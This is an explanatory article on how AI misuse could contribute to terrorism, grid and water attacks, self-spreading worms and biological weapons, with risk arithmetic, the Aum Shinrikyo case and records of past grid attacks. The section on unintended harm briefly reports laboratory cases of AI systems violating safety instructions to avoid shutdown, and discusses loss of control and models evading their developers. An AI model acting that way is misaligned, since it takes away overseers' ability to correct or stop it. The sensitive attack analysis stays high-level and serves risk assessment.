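# AI-aided terrorism, attacks on power grids and other predicted disasters from the misuse of AI

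## Which disasters are predicted, and how they are defined

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Much of it is fraud, fake imagery and computer crime, but some predictions concern large disasters: terrorist attacks, long blackouts, failures of the water supply, malicious software that spreads by itself, and weapons that kill many people at once. These predictions are mainly about general-purpose AI, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such models write text and computer code and answer scientific questions. As AI agents, they also use software tools to carry out many steps with little human direction. Most leading developers run their models with safeguards such as refusals, filters and account monitoring. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's monitoring.

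Official bodies, companies and researchers all predict disasters from the misuse of AI, but their lists differ. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that advanced models may let people without specialist training cause harm in fields that include cybersecurity and biotechnology. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests such models, reports that twelve AI companies have published safety policies for their most advanced models. The dangers those policies cover include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Scholars of terrorism start instead with attacks that use guns and bombs.

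### The scenarios and who would carry them out

Conventional terrorist attacks are shootings, bombings and vehicle attacks, often by a lone attacker or a small cell and sometimes by an organised group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 percent of all terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Washington think tank CSIS. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but they do not expect a sudden wave of sophisticated attacks.

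Attackers can physically damage a power grid's equipment and lines, or they can act through its industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that operate machinery such as pumps, turbines and switches. The feared result is a cascading blackout, in which each failure overloads or disconnects other parts of the grid. A few people can damage local equipment, but researchers' scenarios of a blackout lasting many days across many regions mostly involve attacks by states.

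Attacks on water and other utilities go through the same sort of control systems. The likely attackers are states, hackers who work for them, and criminal gangs that want a ransom. Former US security officials who spoke to Axios singled out water and electricity as vulnerable. One of them, former defence secretary Leon Panetta, worried that AI would help adversaries cut the power and disable the backup systems.

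A worm, or self-spreading malware, copies itself from one computer to the next without further work by the attacker. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the damage from two 2017 worms at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Almost anyone could release a worm. Individual hackers regularly did so between 1998 and 2005, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Scientific American reported that researchers have since built a prototype worm that uses AI to adapt as it spreads, which they kept inside an isolated virtual environment.

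CBRN weapons are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological weapons get most of the attention, because a contagious agent could go on killing far from where it was released. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models a scenario in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. CSIS points out that most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in biological attacks on that scale, partly because an epidemic would also kill their supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake. States could build such weapons too, but Righetti leaves them for separate analysis.

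Organised groups such as Hezbollah already fly drones, and AI could let a drone find its target with less help from an operator. CSIS lists drone attacks on sites that hold CBRN materials as an immediate risk, so this scenario can overlap with the previous one. States and the groups they sponsor are best placed to attempt AI-aided drone attacks, although the basic hardware is sold openly.

The number of people who could attempt an attack depends on what the attack requires. For cyberattacks, Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, use a five-level scale. The numbers of attackers are rough and come from a small survey.

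| Attacker | What one operation can draw on | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | About 1 million |
| Individual professional hacker | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Criminal gang or well-resourced terrorist organisation | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | 100 to 1,000 |
| State with strong cyber forces, such as North Korea or Iran | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 10 to 50 |
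| Most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | About 5 |

The worry about AI, going by the table, is that the number of possible attackers may rise a hundredfold if a model lets professionals working alone do what now takes a gang. The reasoning is different for the states at the top of the scale, which may already have the means to attack but hold back for other reasons. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the US National Security Agency, told Axios that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly.

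### Harm that someone intends and harm that nobody asked for

In each of these scenarios, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, separates such malicious use from malfunctions. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and noted laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

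This sort of disaster could also happen without a terrorist. An AI agent with access to a water company's systems might shut down a treatment plant while carrying out a legitimate task. Misuse and accidents therefore need different remedies. A company that monitors its accounts for hostile requests may catch a malicious user, but that monitoring won't stop an agent that goes wrong while working for an honest one.

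An attack can do harm far beyond what the attacker intended. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and according to Halstead and Righetti its makers designed it to limit the damage to that country, yet it did severe harm around the world. This is still misuse because someone set out to do damage, and the same would be true if an attacker released an AI agent and lost track of it. Accidental escalation between states fits the definition less neatly, since it could begin with a hostile act by people who never wanted a disaster. The former officials who spoke to Axios tended to think such escalation at least as likely as a targeted attack.

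### What counts as catastrophic

California has written one of the few legal definitions. Its law, SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, so the definition decides what they have to look for. Under the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of three things:

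- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An earlier draft set the human toll at more than 100 people, as a California State Assembly committee's analysis shows. Halving that number has a limited effect because the list of acts excludes many disasters. Suppose a chatbot helps a man plan a bombing with ordinary explosives that kills 60 people. The toll is high enough, but on a literal reading the case falls outside the definition because the bomb is not a CBRN weapon and a human directed the whole plot. A ruinous cyberattack on a power grid would count if human hackers left an AI agent to work alone, but not if they supervised it.

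Definitions also differ in how likely a harm must be. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, set a narrower test than California's by requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An epidemic with a one percent chance of happening in a given year is hard to call probable, though a lawyer could reasonably call it foreseeable and material, which is California's test.

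Researchers and companies mostly define disasters by sums of money, and they use larger sums than California does. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion in economic damage, a hundred times California's figure for property damage. Halstead and Righetti find little consensus on where to set the threshold. California counts only damage to property, tangible or intangible, whereas Halstead and Righetti also count lost revenue and reduced consumption, both of which are large in a blackout.

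GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to reach the $100 billion level. It says attacks costing $10 billion appear "qualitatively easier". The table compares the scenarios with each level by size alone, leaving aside California's conditions about what the model did.

| Damage from one event | Scenarios that reach it | Scenarios that fall short |
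|---|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | The worst conventional attacks; many CBRN scenarios | Most shootings and bombings; worms that damage only data |
| $1 billion | Worms on the scale of WannaCry; large blackouts | Nearly all conventional attacks; short local failures of power or water |
| $10 billion | Worms on the scale of NotPetya; regional blackouts of some length | WannaCry as it happened |
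| $100 billion | Worst-case versions of the 2017 worms; a week without power for 100 million people; an epidemic | NotPetya as it happened; every cyberattack on a grid so far |

Conventional terrorism, the most common of these scenarios, meets only the lowest thresholds when disasters are defined by financial damage. An engineered epidemic would meet the threshold in every row of the table, though none has ever happened.

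A figure of "$100 billion" can mean the cost of one event or an average over many possible years. Righetti uses the average. He estimates that AI with certain capabilities would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he equates to about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million a death, and compares with OpenAI's level. In his model, an epidemic that takes off kills 2.5 million people, so at the same value per death it would cost about $20 trillion. By contrast, a $100 billion blackout with a one percent chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. Ranking scenarios by worst case can therefore give quite different results from ranking them by expected loss, and people arguing about AI disasters often switch between the two.

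### Uplift, marginal risk and threat models

Uplift is how much better someone performs a harmful task with AI than with the other resources they have, such as web search. In Righetti's scenario, about 1 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering could make a virus in a laboratory without AI's help, and about 11 percent could with it, an uplift of ten percentage points. These figures are assumptions made for the model, and measuring the real uplift takes an experiment.

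Marginal risk is the risk AI adds to what would exist without it. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker at 0.15 percent without the AI capabilities in question and about 1.0 percent with them, if nobody takes further precautions. The marginal risk is the difference, a little under one percentage point, but his range for the higher figure is wide, from 0.15 to 13 percent. Marginal risk can be small even when uplift is large. If hardly anyone wants to commit the act, or if the police catch most who try, a tenfold rise in the number of capable people adds few attacks.

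California law applies a form of marginal risk by excluding risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained AI model). A developer therefore cannot defend itself by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion is harder to apply when AI rearranges public knowledge. CSIS notes that much of what an attacker would ask for is already online, and that the main change is that AI organises it and fits it to the user. It is debatable whether personalised troubleshooting is "substantially similar" to textbooks, and much of the dispute over AI and weapons is about the same question.

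A threat model is a step-by-step account of who could cause a given harm, how, and what each step requires. In computer security, the term has a narrower meaning: the adversaries and attack paths that a particular target faces. Righetti's threat model has six parts: how many people have a given background, what share could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. AI might change some of these numbers greatly and others not at all.

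An attack's binding constraint, the step that limits attackers most, is worth identifying because making the other steps easier changes little. For worms, Halstead and Righetti argue that the constraint is one narrow skill, writing the very powerful attack code that lets a worm spread through widely used software with no action by the victim. They estimate that if AI gave that skill to a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, the expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. GovAI's study of the grid found no single narrow skill that limits attackers in the same way. A threat model can be used to estimate the size of a risk but, as Halstead and Righetti say, not to settle whether the risk is acceptable.

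### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on these predictions, and each leaves something out.

- Paper models show which steps matter and how the risk would change if AI eased them; they cannot show that their inputs, many of them educated guesses, are right.
- Capability tests show what a model can do on set tasks; they cannot show what a person would achieve with it, and they can err in either direction, since a model may have seen the answers in training or may fail at a point where a human helper would have stepped in.
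- Trials with human participants measure uplift directly; law and safety confine most of them to harmless stand-in tasks, so they cannot show that anyone would complete a weapon.
- Tests of public chatbots show whether safeguards hold when someone asks for help with an attack; they cannot show that the answers would work or that the attacker lacked another source.
- Recorded cases show that real attackers use AI; they rarely show whether the attack would have failed without it, and they miss whatever nobody detected or made public.
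- Forecasts put numbers on events that have no precedent; they cannot stand in for observation, and they age fast. In a survey that Halstead and Righetti ran between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents a round, the median expert expected AI to give hackers the worm-writing skill in 2031, a date that both researchers already thought too late when they published in July 2026.

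## What has held attackers back, and how AI could change it

Most terrorist attacks kill few people. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* lists 779 attacks, which killed an average of 1.44 people each. The main weapon in nearly three quarters of them was an explosive or incendiary device.

Biological weapons account for 0.02 percent of terrorist attacks, according to an estimate cited in *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* (Turner, Marinconz and Shimp, 2025). In the 1984 attack, a religious commune in Oregon that wanted to keep local voters at home on election day gave 751 people food poisoning, but nobody died. Only one attack with a highly dangerous pathogen succeeded between 1975 and 2016, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*. This was the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. Investigators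 concluded that the sender was an American bioweapons researcher who had stolen the material from his own laboratory, and so had training and access that other attackers lack.

Large-scale attacks may be rare because hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale, in which case better tools would change little. Another possible explanation is that some people want to but can't, which would make a tool that helps them dangerous. The main case for the second explanation is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted mass death and spent freely on it but failed in most of its attempts.

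### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara founded the cult in 1984 and taught that only his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary elections, he apparently decided to bring the apocalypse about. By 1995 he had about 10,000 followers in Japan, and ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025) reports 30,000 more in Russia and elsewhere.

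The cult had resources of more than $1 billion in 1995, according to a US Senate subcommittee estimate cited in Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Olson's *Aum Shinrikyo* (1999) reports that one of the cult's leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion. Asahara also had scientists and doctors from Japan's top universities around him. The head of the biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology. But most of the recruits were young and inexperienced, and Olson notes that the cult had little success attracting biologists.

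From 1990 the cult tried to produce and spray two biological agents. It made huge quantities. One member's recollections imply 450 metric tons of the first agent, though Bleek is somewhat suspicious of that figure. The cult sprayed this agent even though tests on mice had shown no clear effect and a member who fell into a production tank had come out healthy. Nobody fell ill, and the police didn't notice the first releases. A second agent, tried in 1993, was no more effective. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a harmful strain of either organism, and that if it had had one, it would probably have failed later, in growing the organism, handling it safely or spreading it.

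The chemical programme got further. In June 1994 the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members released it on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Olson put the death toll at 12 in 1999, and *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, a page from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency (PSIA), gives 13. A 14th victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, so recent reports such as Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) give 14. More than 5,800 injured people received government benefits.

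No other attack on the East Asian list injured as many people, though one in the Chinese city of Urumqi in 2009 killed 184. The cult could have harmed more people with sarin than it did in Tokyo. According to Olson, it had built a plant to make thousands of kilograms a year, but an accident had shut the plant down, and the cult had tried and failed to hire Russian chemical-weapons engineers. It then learned that the police were about to raid it, and attacked in a hurry.

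Researchers draw different lessons from Aum Shinrikyo's failure with biological weapons. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, takes it as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had alleged. Bleek agrees that it is hard but blames the cult's mistakes about as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may make fewer. Bleek's reading leaves more room for AI to help attackers, because good advice can correct mistakes. But advice only helps a group that listens, and Aum had already ignored the results of its own tests on mice.

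### What stood in the way

The case shows six barriers: intent, knowledge, hands-on skill, materials, organisation and secrecy. AI bears on them very unevenly.

Most violent groups do not intend to kill indiscriminately. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, point out that a group with close ties to a local population depends on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, and could lose all three by killing indiscriminately. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had cut itself off from the people around it. Its violence also escalated in stages, and each crime made it harder for the dozen or so members of the inner circle to leave.

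AI can do little about a lack of motive, since someone with no wish to kill gains nothing from a plan for doing it. But it might lead someone who has the wish, and has always thought the act beyond him, to try. Righetti allows for such people in his model of a lone attacker who starts an epidemic. He guesses that three in 100 million science and engineering graduates able to make a virus would try to start an epidemic in a given year, and that AI coaching would double that to six.

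AI could help attackers most by supplying knowledge. The head of Aum's biological programme was a virologist working with bacteria, so he had the wrong specialism, and the cult couldn't recruit someone with the right one. A general-purpose model covers all the specialisms. In a 2024 report quoted by Kempkey and colleagues, the US Department of Homeland Security concluded that language models had already lowered the knowledge barrier for traditional biological agents. It expected enhanced or novel agents to go on requiring experts at most stages. Models have improved enormously since then, so its judgement about enhanced or novel agents is less secure than its judgement about traditional ones.

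Attackers also need to know how to plan an operation. Righetti treats this knowledge separately from laboratory advice because an attacker who can make a weapon may still fail to get it past the authorities.

Hands-on skill is harder to pass on. Researchers call it tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and can't fully put into words, like how to balance on a bicycle. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whose team interviewed Aum's imprisoned members, thought it explained why the cult did better with chemistry than with biology. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he said a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab."

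Not everyone accepts the contrast. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites scholars who think all scientific work depends on tacit knowledge. One of them, Collins, extends the point to bread machines that come with a manual. The accident at Aum's sarin plant gives their view some support.

AI can help a novice troubleshoot a failed experiment by listing likely causes, which used to require an experienced colleague. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for common limits on dangerous capabilities, describes systems that link AI to smart glasses and robots to help with laboratory work as it happens. It also cites Brent and McKelvey (2025), who report that models can already guide users through a demanding piece of virus work. None of the research it cites demonstrates the whole path to a weapon. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted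 said that tacit knowledge also makes AI's contribution to biology hard to measure, which is one reason researchers have begun to run trials with human participants.

A group also loses skills when it loses the people who have them. Broekaert and Clarke write in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that the Islamic State's vehicle bombs grew less lethal towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had died. An AI system that held a group's technical records might reduce such a loss, but it wouldn't replace the engineers' hands-on experience.

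AI helps attackers least with obtaining materials. Nuclear terrorism is the clearest case. Kempkey and colleagues quote the US National Academies as saying that attackers would need the complicity of a state, the failure of its controls, or the failure of the state itself, none of which a chatbot can supply. A chatbot could help someone look for suppliers or invent a cover story, so sellers' checks on their customers matter more as AI improves, but the attacker still has to obtain the materials. Materials are less of an obstacle for attacks through software, which require little more than computers, access to networks and some money.

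Organisation includes the labour a large project needs. Aum had to staff its production sites, and many of the workers probably didn't know what they were helping to make. AI agents could do much of this labour where it consists of reading, writing or programming. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that no model released before 2026 completed a simulated takeover of a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did so in six of ten attempts. An attacker can also run many copies of an agent at once, so the number of attacks may depend on how good the agents are rather than on how many attackers there are.

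Physical work is harder to hand over to AI. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of laboratories in which AI and robots plan and run experiments, notes that human professionals have until recently been at the centre of research and responsible for its safety. Automation would therefore remove some of the people who might notice something wrong. It could also replace accomplices who might refuse to take part. Olson reports that, shortly before the subway attack, an Aum member who was supposed to load biological sprayers for another attack chose not to. An attacker would still need access to a robotic laboratory, and its owner could screen the orders.

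The cult's need for secrecy hindered its weapons work. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material because it feared that investigators would trace the purchases. In 1990, it dismantled its weapons facilities because it mistakenly expected a police raid. Yet the police were not very vigilant. When neighbours complained of a foul smell during one of the 1993 releases, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

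Even so, Montague (2023) argues that a programme able to create a high-consequence biological agent leaves a large footprint, so intelligence gathering is the best defence. AI could shrink that footprint. Kempkey and colleagues observe that it gives an attacker the kind of adaptable guidance that used to come from other people, with the security of working alone. But using a chatbot may leave a record with the company that hosts it, unless the attacker runs an open-weight model.

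### The arithmetic of a chain

Several risk studies put the barriers together in a simple model. An attack consists of steps, and the attacker has to complete all of them:

chance of success = chance at step 1 × chance at step 2 × … × chance at the last step

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage from a successful attack

The chance at each step is the chance of completing it if all the earlier steps have succeeded. The table uses invented numbers for an imaginary five-step attack.

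| Step | Without AI | AI eases only the planning | AI raises every chance by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Technical knowledge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Hands-on work | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Carrying out the attack undetected | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **Chance of success** | **0.0005** | **0.0009** | **about 0.0038** |
| In other words | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 260 |

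Excellent help with planning multiplies the chance of success by 1.8, and even perfect planning would only double it, because the attacker already gets through that step half the time. Help with the materials step could raise the chance of success up to tenfold, which makes that step the binding constraint. The harder a step is now, the more an attacker stands to gain from help with it.

In the last column, each of the five steps remains about as hard as before, but AI makes success at each one 1.5 times as likely. The chance of completing all five is therefore about 7.6 times as high (1.5⁵). Evaluators who test one step at a time might find a modest improvement in each and miss the combined effect.

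Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are ten attempts a year and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. Without AI, the expected number of deaths is 10 × 0.0005 × 10,000, or 50 a year, though in nearly every year the actual number would be zero. If AI raised every chance by half, the expected number would be about 380.

The main dispute is over which column is closer to reality. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides a biological attack into six stages and classes only the first as mainly dependent on information. The barriers at the other stages are physical, institutional or a matter of tacit knowledge, so AI could greatly help someone plan an attack without adding much to the overall risk. The paper also warns that automated laboratories and biological design software are already weakening the later barriers, and that this reassuring conclusion needs regular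 checking.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) comes closer to the last column. It examines ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, against a chain of seven steps and finds that the model could plausibly make four of them easier. The paper acknowledges that this finding rests on subjective judgement. "Easier" may also mean a gain of 50 percent or of 1 percent, a difference that grows when the gains are multiplied across several steps.

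Making the steps of an attack easier may also change who is likely to carry it out. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones, with the powerful more likely to complete any given step. In the model, a biological release that takes many steps probably comes from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

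An invented example shows why. Ten strong groups pass each step of an attack half the time, and 10,000 weak groups pass each step one time in ten. If every group tries a five-step attack once, the expected number of successes is about 0.3 for the strong groups and 0.1 for the weak ones. With three steps, it rises to 1.25 for the strong groups and 10 for the weak ones. Intelligence services can watch ten groups much more easily than 10,000, so reducing the number of steps would weaken the defence that Montague recommends.

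### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The formula is exact if each number is the chance of passing a step after passing the earlier ones. Researchers often have only a separate average for each step, and multiplying those averages can be badly misleading. Suppose ten of 100 groups are experts who always pass both of two laboratory steps, and the other 90 always fail both. The average chance of passing each step is 0.1, so multiplying gives 0.01, but the true share that passes both is 0.1. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* addresses this by estimating the chances separately for each type of attacker.

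The error can also go in the opposite direction. A group that takes on more staff gains skills but becomes easier to infiltrate, so progress on one step may set it back on another.

Attackers also retry. If someone has a one in ten chance of completing a step and can make five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. In the table, changing the hands-on step alone in this way would make the whole attack about four times as likely to succeed. Aum tried repeatedly, but its attempts were far from independent because the same flaws probably ruined one batch after another. Repetition helps attackers who find out what went wrong, so AI may matter most when it helps them troubleshoot. A test that gives each participant one attempt would not measure that help.

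An attacker may also have more than one way to complete a step. If two independent routes each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.19, so a model that includes only one route gives too low an estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* corrects for this in two of its six stages.

Another weakness of these models is that they treat each step as either succeeding or failing. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own models, since a partly successful step can affect both the later steps and the damage. The Tokyo attack would be hard to represent in such a model, because it was hurried and done without the plant the cult had built for the purpose, yet it killed 13 people within a short time and injured thousands.

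Finally, AI may change the number of attempts, which the table holds fixed. If attempts in the invented example doubled from 10 to 20 a year and every chance rose by half, expected deaths would rise from 50 a year to about 760. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning is likely to increase both the number of attempts and their rate of success. They call more severe attacks only "a realistic possibility" because physical obstacles remain. They base these judgments partly on plots in which the attackers had used AI. They give probabilities only for the direction of change and decline to say how large it will be.

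In Righetti's model, AI coaching raises the number of people who could engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, because he assumes the newcomers are less inclined to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Almost no data exist to check that assumption.

### Why terrorists prefer simple weapons

These calculations cover people who attempt a difficult attack, but nearly all terrorists choose an easy one. A complicated weapon ties up money and people for years, exposes them to discovery throughout, and may not work. Guns, vehicles and ordinary bombs are reliable and bring the publicity that most groups want. Broekaert and Clarke cite Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists typically take up technologies that are cheap, easy to get, simple to use, and easy to carry and hide; biological weapons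 lack most of these qualities.

Aum is evidence for this view. The cult had more money than almost any other terrorist group, and it turned to chemical weapons after its biological ones failed. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from weapons that worked. If this view is right, terrorists who adopt AI will use it to do familiar things somewhat better, much as CSIS expects, and the catastrophic scenarios will not happen.

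The reply is that a weapon that is difficult to use now may become simple later. Flying a bomb to a target once required an air force. The Islamic State later built a drone programme without any state's help, and drone attacks by drug cartels in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. The cartels could have adopted drones while still preferring simple weapons, because manufacturers had already done the difficult engineering and sold the result to the public. AI might similarly make tasks such as writing attack software simple, and a chatbot already meets most of Cronin's tests.

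Drones are an imperfect precedent, though. Kempkey and colleagues stress that human skill, not AI knowledge, is what has spread from war zones so far. A drone is also a finished machine, whereas a chatbot's answer is only advice. The reply is therefore most convincing for cyberattacks, where the weapon is code and AI can write it. It is less convincing for biology, and hardly convincing at all for nuclear weapons, because the materials are as hard to get as ever.

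Typical terrorists prefer simple weapons, but the risk of a catastrophe comes mostly from exceptions. Aum returned to biological weapons repeatedly and planned another attempt for the same month as the subway attack. A group with the same aims and better advice would also be an exception, so the fact that only one in 5,000 past attacks was biological is of little use in judging what it could do.

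Terrorists' modest use of AI today doesn't show how they will use it later. Broekaert and Clarke describe a common pattern in which early experiments with a technology go badly, terrorists refine their methods, and effective use then rises sharply until the authorities find ways to counter it. They expect AI to make the worst cases more severe and the likelier ones, such as propaganda and planning, only moderately worse, but they add that small gains in efficiency can compound over time.

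## What a catastrophic grid attack would require

Aum Shinrikyo had to build its own chemical plant, but someone who wants to black out a country can use equipment the utilities have already installed, and may be able to reach it over a network. This removes the problem of obtaining materials, which stops many other plots. But keeping a grid down for long is hard, for reasons that have more to do with electricity than with computers.

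### How grids fail and recover

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that operators forecast demand minutes, hours and days ahead. They also hold some stations in reserve. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 60 cycles a second in North America or 50 in Europe. The frequency rises when there is too much supply. Operators also have to hold the voltage steady in every part of the network.

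Large machines can burn out if the frequency or voltage strays too far from normal. Protective devices disconnect them automatically to prevent this, but that shifts their load to the rest of the grid. Suppose three lines carry 100 units of power each and none can carry more than 140. If one line fails, the other two must carry 150 each, so their protective devices disconnect them as well and the region they supply loses power. A failure that spreads this way is called a cascading blackout. Operators guard against it by leaving enough spare capacity for the grid to survive the loss of any one large component. As a last resort, automatic systems cut off some customers to keep power flowing to the rest.

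These defences failed in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. Both grids collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the investigators' final report. Nobody had attacked the grids. Digital Substation describes a combination of ordinary faults: most renewable plants ran in a mode that did nothing to steady the voltage, several conventional plants did less to steady it than they should have, and some generators disconnected too early.

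Restarting a grid after a total blackout is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few stations that can start on their own, or draw power from a neighbouring grid. They then reconnect stations and customers gradually, keeping supply and demand balanced. After Spain's blackout, restoration took 12 to 16 hours with help from France and Morocco, and the International Energy Agency calls that rapid.

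All of this assumes the machines are intact. Large transformers are the hardest to replace. They raise the voltage of electricity to send it long distances and lower it again near the customer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that a new one can take years to arrive. The New York Times' *The Blackout That Could Devastate America* (2026) describes American transformers as ageing and hand-built, and warns that a blackout could last for years if enough of them failed. A store of spares would shorten the wait. Congress has told the Department of Energy to assess options for one, but the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid* notes that in 2023 government auditors found no actionable objectives or time frames for the work.

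An attacker faces a trade-off between how widely an outage spreads and how long it lasts. A cascading failure can spread across a continent in seconds, but operators can usually restore power within hours or days. To do longer-lasting damage, the attacker would have to destroy transformers one by one.

### What attackers have managed so far

Attackers have caused a handful of blackouts, all either short or local. The table's last column multiplies the number of customers affected by the longest reported duration, which overstates the disruption because many customers got their power back sooner.

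| Attack | Means | Who lost power | For how long | Customer-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Gunfire | No large outage | Repairs took nearly four weeks | Close to zero |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Cyberattack | About 225,000 customers | Three to six hours | 1.35 million |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Cyberattack | About a fifth of the city's supply | About an hour | Under 1 million |
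| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire | About 45,000 customers | Up to four days | 4.3 million |
| Poland, December 2025 | Cyberattack | No reported loss to customers | Short stoppage at one plant | Close to zero |

The attack on Ukraine in 2015 was the first cyberattack known to have caused a blackout. Hunton's *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack* says that the attackers studied the victims' systems for about six months, then struck several times within half an hour. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) puts the outage at three hours for one regional company's substations, while the Cyber Escalation Atlas' *Ukraine Power Grid Attack (2015)* gives about six hours for manual restoration across three regions. Staff were able to switch the power back on by hand because the heavy equipment still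 worked, but they had to run the grid with reduced control for a good while afterwards.

A year later attackers returned with more specialised software and blacked out part of Kyiv, but the outage lasted only about an hour. When Russia began trying to do lasting damage to Ukraine's grid in October 2022, it used missiles and drones.

The surprising entry in the table is Moore County, where gunfire at two substations cut off a fifth as many customers as the hackers did in Ukraine. Some of those customers lost power for days, so the total disruption may have been three times as large. Simple physical attacks also have limits. The attack on Metcalf, an important station, did millions of dollars in damage, but the operators still routed power around it. That makes it a partial counterexample to a warning published in Lawfare that a coordinated attack on a few critical points of the US grid would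 be disastrous.

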